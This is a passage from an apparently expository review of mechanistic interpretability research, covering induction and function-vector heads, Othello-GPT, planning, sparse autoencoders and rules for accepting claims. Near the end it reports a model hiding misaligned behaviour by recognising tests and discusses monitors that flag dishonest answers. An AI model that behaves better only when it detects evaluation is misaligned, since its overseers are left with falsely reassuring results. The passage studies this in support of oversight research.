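- **FV score.** They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector (FV) score, and the overlap was 5 to 15% in the others. But the top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores would therefore also remove some that work partly as FV heads.

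To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads they spared the top 2% of FV heads, and when they removed FV heads they spared the top 2% of induction heads. They ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. The results depended on the outcome measure:

| Heads removed, with exclusion | Accuracy after ten examples | Advantage of late tokens over early ones |
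|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, about the same loss as from removing random heads | Larger loss in models above 345 million parameters |
| FV heads | Large loss | Smaller loss |

The 2022 paper used the second measure, which is the model's prediction error on the 50th token of a text minus its error on the 500th. A higher value means the model gains more from a long context. Much of the apparent contradiction arose because researchers used the name "in-context learning" for both measures.

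*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on three other models and found the same double pattern. It also measured the damage at each position in the text, and the results suggest why the measures differ. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing FV heads levels off, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing. Suppose removing FV heads raises the error by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token. The difference between the two errors stays the same, so the measure based on that difference shows no loss. If removing induction heads raises the error by 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, that measure falls by 0.2, although the total damage is smaller.

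The accuracy result may favour FV heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their causal effect on tasks like those in the final test, but selected induction heads only by where they attend. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which guards against memorised details but does not remove this advantage. Induction heads may also have backups that hide their importance. Neither point explains why induction heads mattered more on the other measure.

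Checkpoints from seven Pythia models also showed a connection between the two kinds of head. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no head changed from FV to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more abstract FV mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may do both jobs throughout, but this fits less well with the large damage from removing FV heads that have low induction scores.

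To test whether a more abstract ability depends on induction, researchers can prevent induction during training and see whether the ability still develops. This is a better test than observing that induction appears first, which cannot show that the later ability needs it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses this design on models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, omitting from the training objective any tokens that a model could predict by copying.

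Other recent work makes the distinction between the two less clear. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave a model sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 examples, the model followed this off-by-one rule 86% of the time. Ablating six heads reduced this to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy. Path patching suggests that these heads work much like induction heads, except that they carry forward a function, "add one", instead of a token.

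*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined a similar overlap in Gemma-2-2B, using sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same size did not help. With the vector added, ablating seven heads that perform induction on abstract patterns reduced ABA accuracy to 65%, and ablating nine heads that turn the pattern into an actual token reduced it to 13%. For ABB, ablating the pattern heads made no difference. The vector can replace some or all of what the pattern heads supply, but the model still needs other heads to use it.

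*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector (FV) heads into those that promote the right answer and those that work against it. Ablating the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. Ablating both groups together therefore measures only their net effect.

The evidence now suggests that FV heads matter more than induction heads for learning a task from a few examples, at least in models above a billion parameters. Induction heads matter more for how much a model's predictions improve as the context gets longer. The dispute began because studies used two different outcome measures, and the overlap between the two kinds of head made that difference harder to notice.

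### What moved opinion

Most of the progress in the dispute over facts came from clarifying the question. Hase and colleagues distinguished where a fact is located in the model during a run from where an edit can change it, so a successful edit no longer had to count for or against tracing. Wang and Veitch then added the control that earlier editing studies lacked, an equally well-trained edit at a random location.

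Better controls have also advanced the dispute over directions more than argument has. After the exchange in 2023 and 2024, both groups had the same numbers but still described them differently. One useful control compares a learned direction with the whole activation, and another runs DAS to search for a rule that the model doesn't follow. Either side could accept the results without first agreeing on what an illusion is.

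For in-context learning, the change came from measuring both outcomes in the same models and not ablating the heads that scored highly on both counts. Neither step needed a new tool, since mean ablation was already standard, and the earlier studies could have made the same comparison.

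## Disputes about what a model represents

In the disputes about location, both sides agreed that the model had the fact or ability and argued about where it was. Other disputes are about whether a model represents something at all. A failed detection matters more here because one side may take it as evidence that the representation does not exist.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was lists of moves, such as "A4", with no board positions. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the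 time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues claimed that the network keeps track of the board.

They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear (two layers) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form. They also changed the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed one altered square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.12, so the board information affects the network's output.

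In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

To see why, let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product

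$$c = sp$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the network stores $s$ and $p$ in two separate directions. A disc is black when both are 1 and when both are −1, and white in the other two cases. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of $s$ and $p$, which averages zero over the two black cases and zero over the two white ones, so no cut-off can separate them. A two-layer probe can, because $sp = |s + p| - 1$ when both are 1 or −1.

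About 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would therefore score 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%. The linear black-and-white probes in the two papers scored between 75% and 80%, so they were apparently detecting which squares had discs but almost completely failing to detect the discs' colour.

Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the original edits, with 0.10 errors on average. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network computes these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same improvement from relabelling, and a linear probe that worked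 even on a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the tests to seven model families, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and supports the claim that these models learn the board.

One control was weak. The linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a random network scored 34 to 37%, well below the 53% from always answering "empty", so these scores probably understate what a random network allows. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a stricter baseline, the board if no disc ever changed colour. Anyone can work that out from the list of moves without following the rules for flipping discs, so only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network follows them. By this standard, the claim is best supported for "mine" and "yours".

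Later work has questioned how the network uses its representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then computes the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in 1,000 late-game positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using it.

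*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues that found the network's representation of the board fragile, especially for boards with the same legal moves. The paper's explanation is that training directly rewards the network for tracking squares that affect the next move but only indirectly for tracking the others, so the network should represent the others less well. Its experiments support this.

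In 2024 a researcher writing as Robert_AIZI reported that a sparse autoencoder, a form of dictionary learning, found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Probing the network and editing its activations had already shown that it tracks the board, so this result is mainly evidence about how well the autoencoder finds features.

The evidence now favours a linear representation of the board from the current player's point of view, though it is less reliable for squares that don't affect the next move. Linear and non-linear probes gave conflicting results because the researchers chose to test whether each disc was black or white. Both results were correct for that variable, but neither showed how the network represents a disc.

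### Whether language models plan ahead

A model finishing a rhyming couplet could choose the last word before starting the line, or write the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the last word first. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit". They traced its computation through dictionary features and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

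Probing studies usually ask the weaker question of whether a later word is readable from an earlier activation. The model computes its activation $h_t$ at position $t$ from the text so far, $x_{\le t}$. If $w$ is a later word, then

$$I(h_t; w) \le I(x_{\le t}; w)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The activation can't contain more information about the later word than the text already does. Many readers would guess "rabbit" after "grab it", so the fact that a probe can do so is weak evidence of a plan.

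*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with predictors that used only the text. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. A language model marked the main events and labelled each one by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. The text-only predictors used a separate model's numerical summary of the same text.

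The scores below are average precision, which is 1 when a probe ranks every event with a label above every event without it.

| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over constant guessing | Gain over the better text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

In every model, the probes beat constant guessing for at least four events ahead, but beyond the next event they never significantly beat both text-only predictors. Their success at longer range therefore adds little support for planning. Their failure to beat both predictors isn't evidence against planning, though, since a strong text predictor may extract the same information a model uses for its plan.

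Even an advantage over text may not indicate a plan. Jung and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues for the alternative that the model computes information for its current prediction that also happens to be useful later. The same problem arises with rhyme, because a model may represent the sound of "grab it" while reading it and use that sound again at the end of the next line.

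Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models along the probe's direction for events that change relationships. In OLMo, the share of such events rose or fell as intended at the two highest strengths, but the writing got somewhat worse. In Gemma, steering gave no comparable control in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, although Gemma's events were the easiest to predict. Because they applied the steering at every token, it could have changed each event while the model was writing it. The OLMo result therefore shows that the direction affects the story, but not that the model planned any event in advance.

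A better test is to change the activation once, well before the expected word, and then examine the words in between. Jung and colleagues attribute this standard to Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who require an effect on both the later word and the text that prepares for it. For example, a model that already represents "accountant" as the coming word should write "an" before it instead of "a".

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
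|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the later word | The information is available early | The text alone may make the word predictable |
| An early intervention changes the later word | The early activation affects that word | The words in between may not depend on it |
| The intervention also changes the words in between to fit | The future word shapes the present | Other models and positions may differ |

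The "green" experiment comes closest to the last row, since the whole line changed to suit its new ending. But it tested one model on a task in which the ending is unusually constrained. Jung and colleagues report that Ma and Rui (2026) intervened on future rhymes and found effects that varied by model and position, and that Hanna and Ameisen found that planning depends on model size.

Some models therefore plan some rhymes, but we have no good basis for saying that language models in general do or do not plan. Information about later tokens can be readable from a model's activations without affecting the token it is writing now, and this distinction resolves part of the conflict. The rest may reflect real differences between models, in which case a positive result in one and a negative result in another don't contradict each other.

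### Whether dictionary features are real

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders hope that each feature will correspond to a concept the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so in 2025 several groups tested the features on practical tasks. If the features capture the right concepts, a classifier that uses a few of those features should generalise well.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on up to 128 sparse autoencoder features with five standard methods that use the raw activations. They used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They focused on conditions where good features should help most, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and test data unlike the training data. Adding the sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods brought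 no consistent improvement.

Their results also show how a weak comparison can create an apparent success:

| Comparison | Datasets on which dictionary probes won |
|---|---|
| Both methods use only the last token | 2.2% |
| Dictionary probes can also use the whole prompt | 19.6% |
| Both can use the whole prompt | 8.7% |

A companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

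A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature tracks something definite, but its description was too broad.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether probes could detect harmful requests in new datasets with new jailbreaks. A linear probe on raw activations in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the same scale. Probes on a single dictionary feature did worse. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on data like their training data but lost more accuracy on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders.

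The team considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case a linear probe succeeds by combining many other concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the dictionary failed to learn it. The dictionary also loses information, since a linear probe on its rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data.

In a reply, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment was a poor test of the features. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, he said, because a classifier built from a few human concepts isn't guaranteed to be more robust. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own results. A member of the DeepMind team answered Marks that a good dictionary should at least have come close to matching ordinary probes, and that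 the remaining gap was still evidence against the dictionary.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering in two Gemma models. Their 500 concepts per test came from descriptions that a language model had written for dictionary features. For steering, another language model rated from 0 to 2 how well each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The table shows some of the average results:

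| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

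Choosing a different feature from the same dictionary raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from poor descriptions. But counting words did equally well, so the passages were easy to classify and a high score is weak evidence about the features. The steering results also make it hard to treat poor performance as a sign that a direction is not real, because linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than dictionary features.

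In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied with better labels, which they got by matching features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score but remained below prompting. They credit the improvement to how they selected and labelled the features. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper says it chose a strength for each concept.

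The two studies also measure different things. AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole dictionary, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested up to 50 well-matched features per site and layer. When they sampled features at random and used the published descriptions, their results largely agreed with AxBench. So some features steer well, but the typical feature, used with its published description, does not.

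### What feature scores measure

Researchers often select features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour, then expect an intervention on them to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations in general can't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose an activation has two entries and the second is always 0 in the data. The two possible outputs

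$$F = h_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = h_1 + 5h_2$$

agree on every example, so every correlation and every probe will be identical for both. Yet raising $h_2$ by 1 changes the first output by 0 and the second by 5.

In tests on four pairs of models and dictionaries, gradients predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output better than probes did. In cases where ablation had an effect, gradients were right 91 to 97% of the time and probes 17 to 35%. The probes did worse than a coin toss, probably in part because they covered only the final token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

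*From Isolation to Entanglement* gives further evidence that a feature can correspond to a real property and still be a poor tool for controlling it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on sentences with four known properties, including tense and sentiment. Most features responded to only one property, but each property was spread over about ten features, and steering the best one often changed other properties.

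Very large activations can distort the scores too. In some models, a few enormous values place up to 99.9% of the variation in the activations along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that different training runs rebuild this direction from different features. For example, a dictionary can represent (2, 0) as twice the feature (1, 0), or as the sum

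$$(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$$

with strengths of $\sqrt2$ on two features of length one. Ablating one of the pair leaves an unwanted 1 or −1 in the second entry, which the other feature normally cancels. The ablation can do serious damage even though the model never used either feature as a separate unit.

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects did not recur in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The direction also inflates reconstruction scores. One dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

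This problem does not explain most of the poor results on practical tasks. The studies that reported these results relied mainly on the Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction was weaker and 80 to 92% of the top features already recurred. Recurrence also does not prove that a feature is real, because two runs can produce the same error.

### Whether poor performance counts against the features

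*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four properties of dictionary features: whether they recover a known structure, whether their descriptions are accurate, whether the model uses them, and whether they are useful. Success or failure on one does not settle the others. The 2025 studies mainly measured usefulness, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the model uses the features.

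How much these losses bear on whether the features are real depends on how often a dictionary of real concepts would lose to an ordinary probe. Suppose it would lose on 80% of tasks, and a dictionary of meaningless features on 98%. One loss would lower the probability that the features are real from 50% to 45%, and four independent losses would lower it to 31%. Marks's objection is, in effect, that the first figure should be much closer to 98%, which would make the losses nearly worthless as evidence. The DeepMind team thought it was lower than that.

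The losses were also not independent, because Kantamneni and colleagues, the DeepMind team and AxBench all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma models. A flaw in Gemma Scope could have affected all three, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on a Llama model with a different set of dictionaries.

There is now fairly strong evidence that current dictionary features are a poor choice for detecting a concept when labelled examples of it exist. The evidence on whether the model uses those features is much weaker, and the answer probably differs from feature to feature. Even the critics found some features useful for exploration. The DeepMind team, for instance, noticed a feature for question marks and discovered that, in the team's training data, only the harmless examples contained questions. The two sides had different estimands (whether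 the features are useful and whether they are real), and they also disagreed about how closely usefulness and reality are connected.

### When a failed detection is evidence of absence

A negative result is evidence against a representation only to the extent that the test would have detected it. The linear black-and-white probe would have failed on any network that stored ownership and turn separately, however accurately the network represented the board. Its failure on Othello-GPT was therefore strong evidence against a linear code for colour but almost no evidence against a board representation. Researchers could have learned this in advance by testing the probe on artificial activations built from $s$ and $p$.

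For planning, the same problem arises with position. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a plan exists and, if it does, it is equally likely to be at any of ten positions. Also suppose that a test at the right position finds it 80% of the time and that false positives occur 1% of the time. One negative result at a random position lowers the probability of a plan only to 48%. Negative results at all ten positions would lower it to 17%, assuming independent errors. A positive control also has to come from the same model. Successful steering in OLMo shows that the method can work, but not that the same steering strengths were high enough for Gemma.

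Researchers can measure how often a dictionary misses a concept by testing it on planted features. Korznikov and colleagues found that most designs recovered about 8% of them. At that rate, and with no false positives, failing to find a concept lowers the probability that it is present from 50% to 48%. For harmful intent, the linear probe had already shown that the information was present, so the missing feature could only be evidence about how the model encodes that information or how well the dictionary had learned it.

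## Rules for accepting a claim and acting on it

A researcher who has estimated how likely a claim is to be true still has to decide whether to report it as established, and a developer has to decide whether to rely on it. Several recent proposals give rules for the researcher's decision. Most require a claim to pass more than one kind of test, which keeps out false claims but also rejects many true ones.

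### Proposed rules

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule for circuits in models that handle several languages. Suppose researchers think they have found the circuit that decides whether a French translation uses a masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive form. The outcome measure is the log-odds of the inclusive form at the first point where the French text has to commit to a gender. The circuit then has to behave as follows:

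| Requirement | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | The measure falls by at least a set amount |
| Sufficiency | Patch the circuit from a sentence with a different gender requirement | The measure moves in the predicted direction by at least a set amount |
| Invariance | Patch the circuit from a sentence with the same meaning in another language | The measure hardly changes |
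| Invariance | Patch a different circuit that carries only surface cues, such as the language of the text | The measure hardly changes |

The circuit's score is the share of randomly sampled interventions that turn out as predicted. Long accepts the circuit if the score reaches a cut-off both overall and within each source language. Researchers set the cut-off by running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a value that only a small share of them reach.

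The paper sets out a protocol without results, so nobody knows the rule's true-positive rate. A circuit can also pass without meeting every requirement. If a quarter of the sampled interventions are ablations, a circuit that fails every ablation can still score 75% and pass a 70% cut-off. A separate cut-off for each row of the table would prevent this. Every row uses patching or ablation with the same outcome measure, so a bad measure would affect them all.

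Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from May 2026, is meant to address shared errors of this kind. Its main pages name no author, and it is best read as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It assesses a claim on five dimensions, including whether interventions support it and whether it holds in other models, then assigns it one of five tiers. The fourth tier, "triangulated", requires methods whose failure modes do not overlap. *Verdict Tier 4* requires researchers to state each method's assumptions, report how far the methods' circuits overlap, and make at least three testable predictions, with at least two confirmed by different methods. Running activation patching twice with different stand-in values counts only as replication. A claim drops back a tier if its methods turn out to share a hidden assumption.

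One of the framework's own examples of triangulation fits this standard poorly. The example is the set of heads in the indirect-object circuit on which Wang and colleagues' analysis, ACDC and EAP-IG all agree. All three rely on patching or an approximation to it, so the corrupted prompts could cause the same error in each. The framework's other example, induction heads, is stronger because the evidence comes from attention patterns, weights, changes during training and ablation.

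*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) describes a Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline. Researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and fix the criteria for success before they generate the test data. They then intervene at several strengths, with controls, and finally test the claim under new conditions without readjusting any settings. Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, and the pre-set thresholds rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. In a blind test of one mechanism on 300 new networks, 97.8% of positive predictions were right, and the test found 92% of true cases.

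The strength of that result depends on how common true cases were. If half of the networks were true cases, a positive prediction had a likelihood ratio of about 44. If 90% were, the ratio was only about 5, because most positive predictions would have been right anyway. The pipeline is designed for claims about populations of networks, and researchers studying one large language model can't train 300 new copies of it.

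In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) make a less demanding proposal that requires only disclosure. They want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For a patching study, the assumptions might be that the circuit includes every route to the answer, that patching does not activate a dormant route, and that the outcome measure captures the behaviour.

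Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and also found none. This larger audit adds little to the finding because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. Lin and Liu also complain that Wang and colleagues never addressed parallel routes, which is a bit unfair because Wang and colleagues reported backup heads. Still, disclosure has an advantage over the other rules because it rejects no claims and helps readers see which rival explanations they still need to consider.

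### The price of requiring every test

Suppose a rule requires three tests, such as necessity, sufficiency and invariance. Each one passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the results are independent. The shares of claims that pass all three are

$$0.8^3 = 0.512 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2^3 = 0.008$$

The rule accepts 51% of true claims and 0.8% of false ones. Among 1,000 claims of which 200 are true, it accepts about 102 true claims and 6 false ones, and rejects the other 98 true claims. For the rule to accept 80% of true claims, each test would have to pass about 93% of them.

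Redundancy makes this worse, and the whole cost falls on true claims. In the "or" network, $a$ does help to produce the output, but ablating it alone changes nothing. Suppose that when a component has a backup, the necessity test passes a true claim only 20% of the time, no more often than a false one. The chance that the claim passes all three tests falls to

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$$

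The rule still accepts 0.8% of false claims. If half of all true claims concern components with backups, it accepts only 32% of true claims overall. More prompts would not help, because the backup takes over every time.

Long points out that several redundant circuits may all pass. This happens when each signal supplies part of the output. If the output is the average of $a$ and $b$, ablating either one lowers it by half its full value, and restoring either one raises it by the same amount. With a required change of 0.4, the circuits {$a$}, {$b$} and {$a$, $b$} all pass. When each signal is a full backup for the other, {$a$} and {$b$} fail necessity and only {$a$, $b$} passes. Redundancy can therefore leave a researcher with several accepted circuits, or with none if nobody tested the two signals together.

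Redundancy can also empty what Mechanistic Validity calls the robust core, the components that every method selects. If one mask keeps only $a$ and another keeps only $b$, they share no components, even though each contains a working route. Even without redundancy, if three methods each find a real component 80% of the time, independently, the core will contain only about 51% of the real components. The components in the core are therefore good ones to trust, but the core is a poor estimate of the whole circuit.

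### What a graded verdict preserves

A pass-or-fail rule treats a claim that failed one test like a claim that failed all three. Using the same rates and a starting probability of 20%, the number of passes gives much more information:

| Tests passed | Share of true claims | Share of false claims | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 | 94% |
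| 2 | 38.4% | 9.6% | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 38.4% | ¼ | 6% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 51.2% | 1/64 | 0.4% |

If we know only that the rule rejected a claim, the probability that the claim is true is 11%. That average includes claims with a 50% chance of being true and claims with a chance well below 1%. Nearly four fifths of the true claims that the rule rejects pass two of the three tests.

The verdict also needs to distinguish a failed test from one that nobody ran. A claim that passed two tests stands at 80% if nobody ran the third and at 50% if it failed the third, though under a strict rule it is not accepted in either case.

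Mechanistic Validity avoids a single score for this reason. Its *Design Principles* recommend reporting which dimensions have evidence and which do not, and treating partial verdicts such as "causally suggestive" as ordinary, publishable results. The framework also holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. This rule makes sense for a conclusion that needs every dimension, such as a claim that the same circuit operates in several models. But it is too harsh as a rule for belief, since the probability of a claim with two passes and one failure has still risen from 20% to 50%.

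Which tests a claim fails can matter as much as how many it fails. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) provides a checklist that a language model can apply to a paper's claim about a circuit. In its demonstration, a toy explanation of the indirect-object task met most of the criteria, but the analysis had not been repeated from several starting points or tested for what happens when two components tie during pruning. Other circuits might therefore work equally well, which is a reason to avoid calling this one *the* circuit, but there is little reason to doubt that it can do the task. If the analysis had instead lacked a null baseline, a reader should worry that the method would have found a circuit anywhere.

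### When to act on a claim

How probable a claim has to be before someone acts on it depends on what the mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm (acting when it is false) and $C_M$ the cost of a miss (not acting when it is true). Each cost is measured against the right decision in the same situation. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and not acting has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Acting is better when

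$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

To justify acting on the claim, its odds must exceed $C_F/C_M$, so a fixed acceptance rule is right only for some values of that ratio. In the table above, three passes give odds of 16 to 1 and two passes give even odds. Acting only after three passes is therefore right for someone who thinks a false alarm is between 1 and 16 times as bad as a miss. Someone who considers a miss worse should often act after two.

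Consider a monitor that reads a model's activations and flags answers that may be dishonest. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is dishonest, and the monitor flags 70% of dishonest answers and 5% of honest ones. The odds that a flagged answer is dishonest are 14 to 99, a probability of 12%. If missing a dishonest answer costs 20 units, the right response depends on the cost of a false alarm:

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Justified at 12%? |
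|---|---|---|---|
| Send the answer to a human reviewer | 1 | 4.8% | Yes |
| Block the answer | 5 | 20% | No |

Over 10,000 answers, the monitor flags 70 dishonest answers and 495 honest ones, and misses 30 dishonest ones. The total loss is 495 + 600 = 1,095 units if every flagged answer is reviewed, 2,000 if there is no monitor, and 2,475 + 600 = 3,075 if every flagged answer is blocked. Reviewing flagged answers is therefore justified and blocking them is not, even though the monitor and the belief are the same in both cases.

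A second monitor could justify blocking. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, an answer that both flag has a 66% probability of being dishonest. If it repeats the first monitor's result half the time, that probability falls to about 19%, just short of the threshold. Two probes trained on the same labelled conversations could easily be that dependent. Blocking an honest answer does more harm than reviewing one, so blocking needs a stricter rule. A developer might review answers that one monitor flags, but start blocking answers that both flag only after measuring how often the monitors make the same mistake.

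These thresholds assume that the response works. If reviewers recognise only half of the dishonest answers they see, a review prevents half the harm, and its threshold rises from 4.8% to about 9%.

### Usefulness as the test

The reviewer needs to know only how often the monitor is right, not how it works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view of the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, explains why the team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. Success on a good proxy task would lead researchers to believe they had moved closer to that goal.

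Their main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises tests to learn that the original result was too reassuring.

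For much of 2024, the team measured progress on its sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nanda and colleagues now think they learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful requests. The team advises trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and moving to complicated ones only if those fail.

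Success on a task still needs controls. If subtracting any direction of the same size raised misaligned behaviour to 8%, the increase would not be evidence about test recognition in particular. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, also warns of Goodhart's law: the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is that performance on it will stop reflecting progress towards the real goal. For example, a monitor tuned on staged lies may get better at recognising the staging without getting better at detecting lies.

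Usefulness also depends on the task and the available alternatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one study that improved search across languages by removing information about which language a text is in, and another that used such information to control the language of a model's answers. In the second study, a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one computed from dictionary features scored 42.3. That is a strong reason to use raw activations for controlling the language of answers. However, the two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the dictionary alone.

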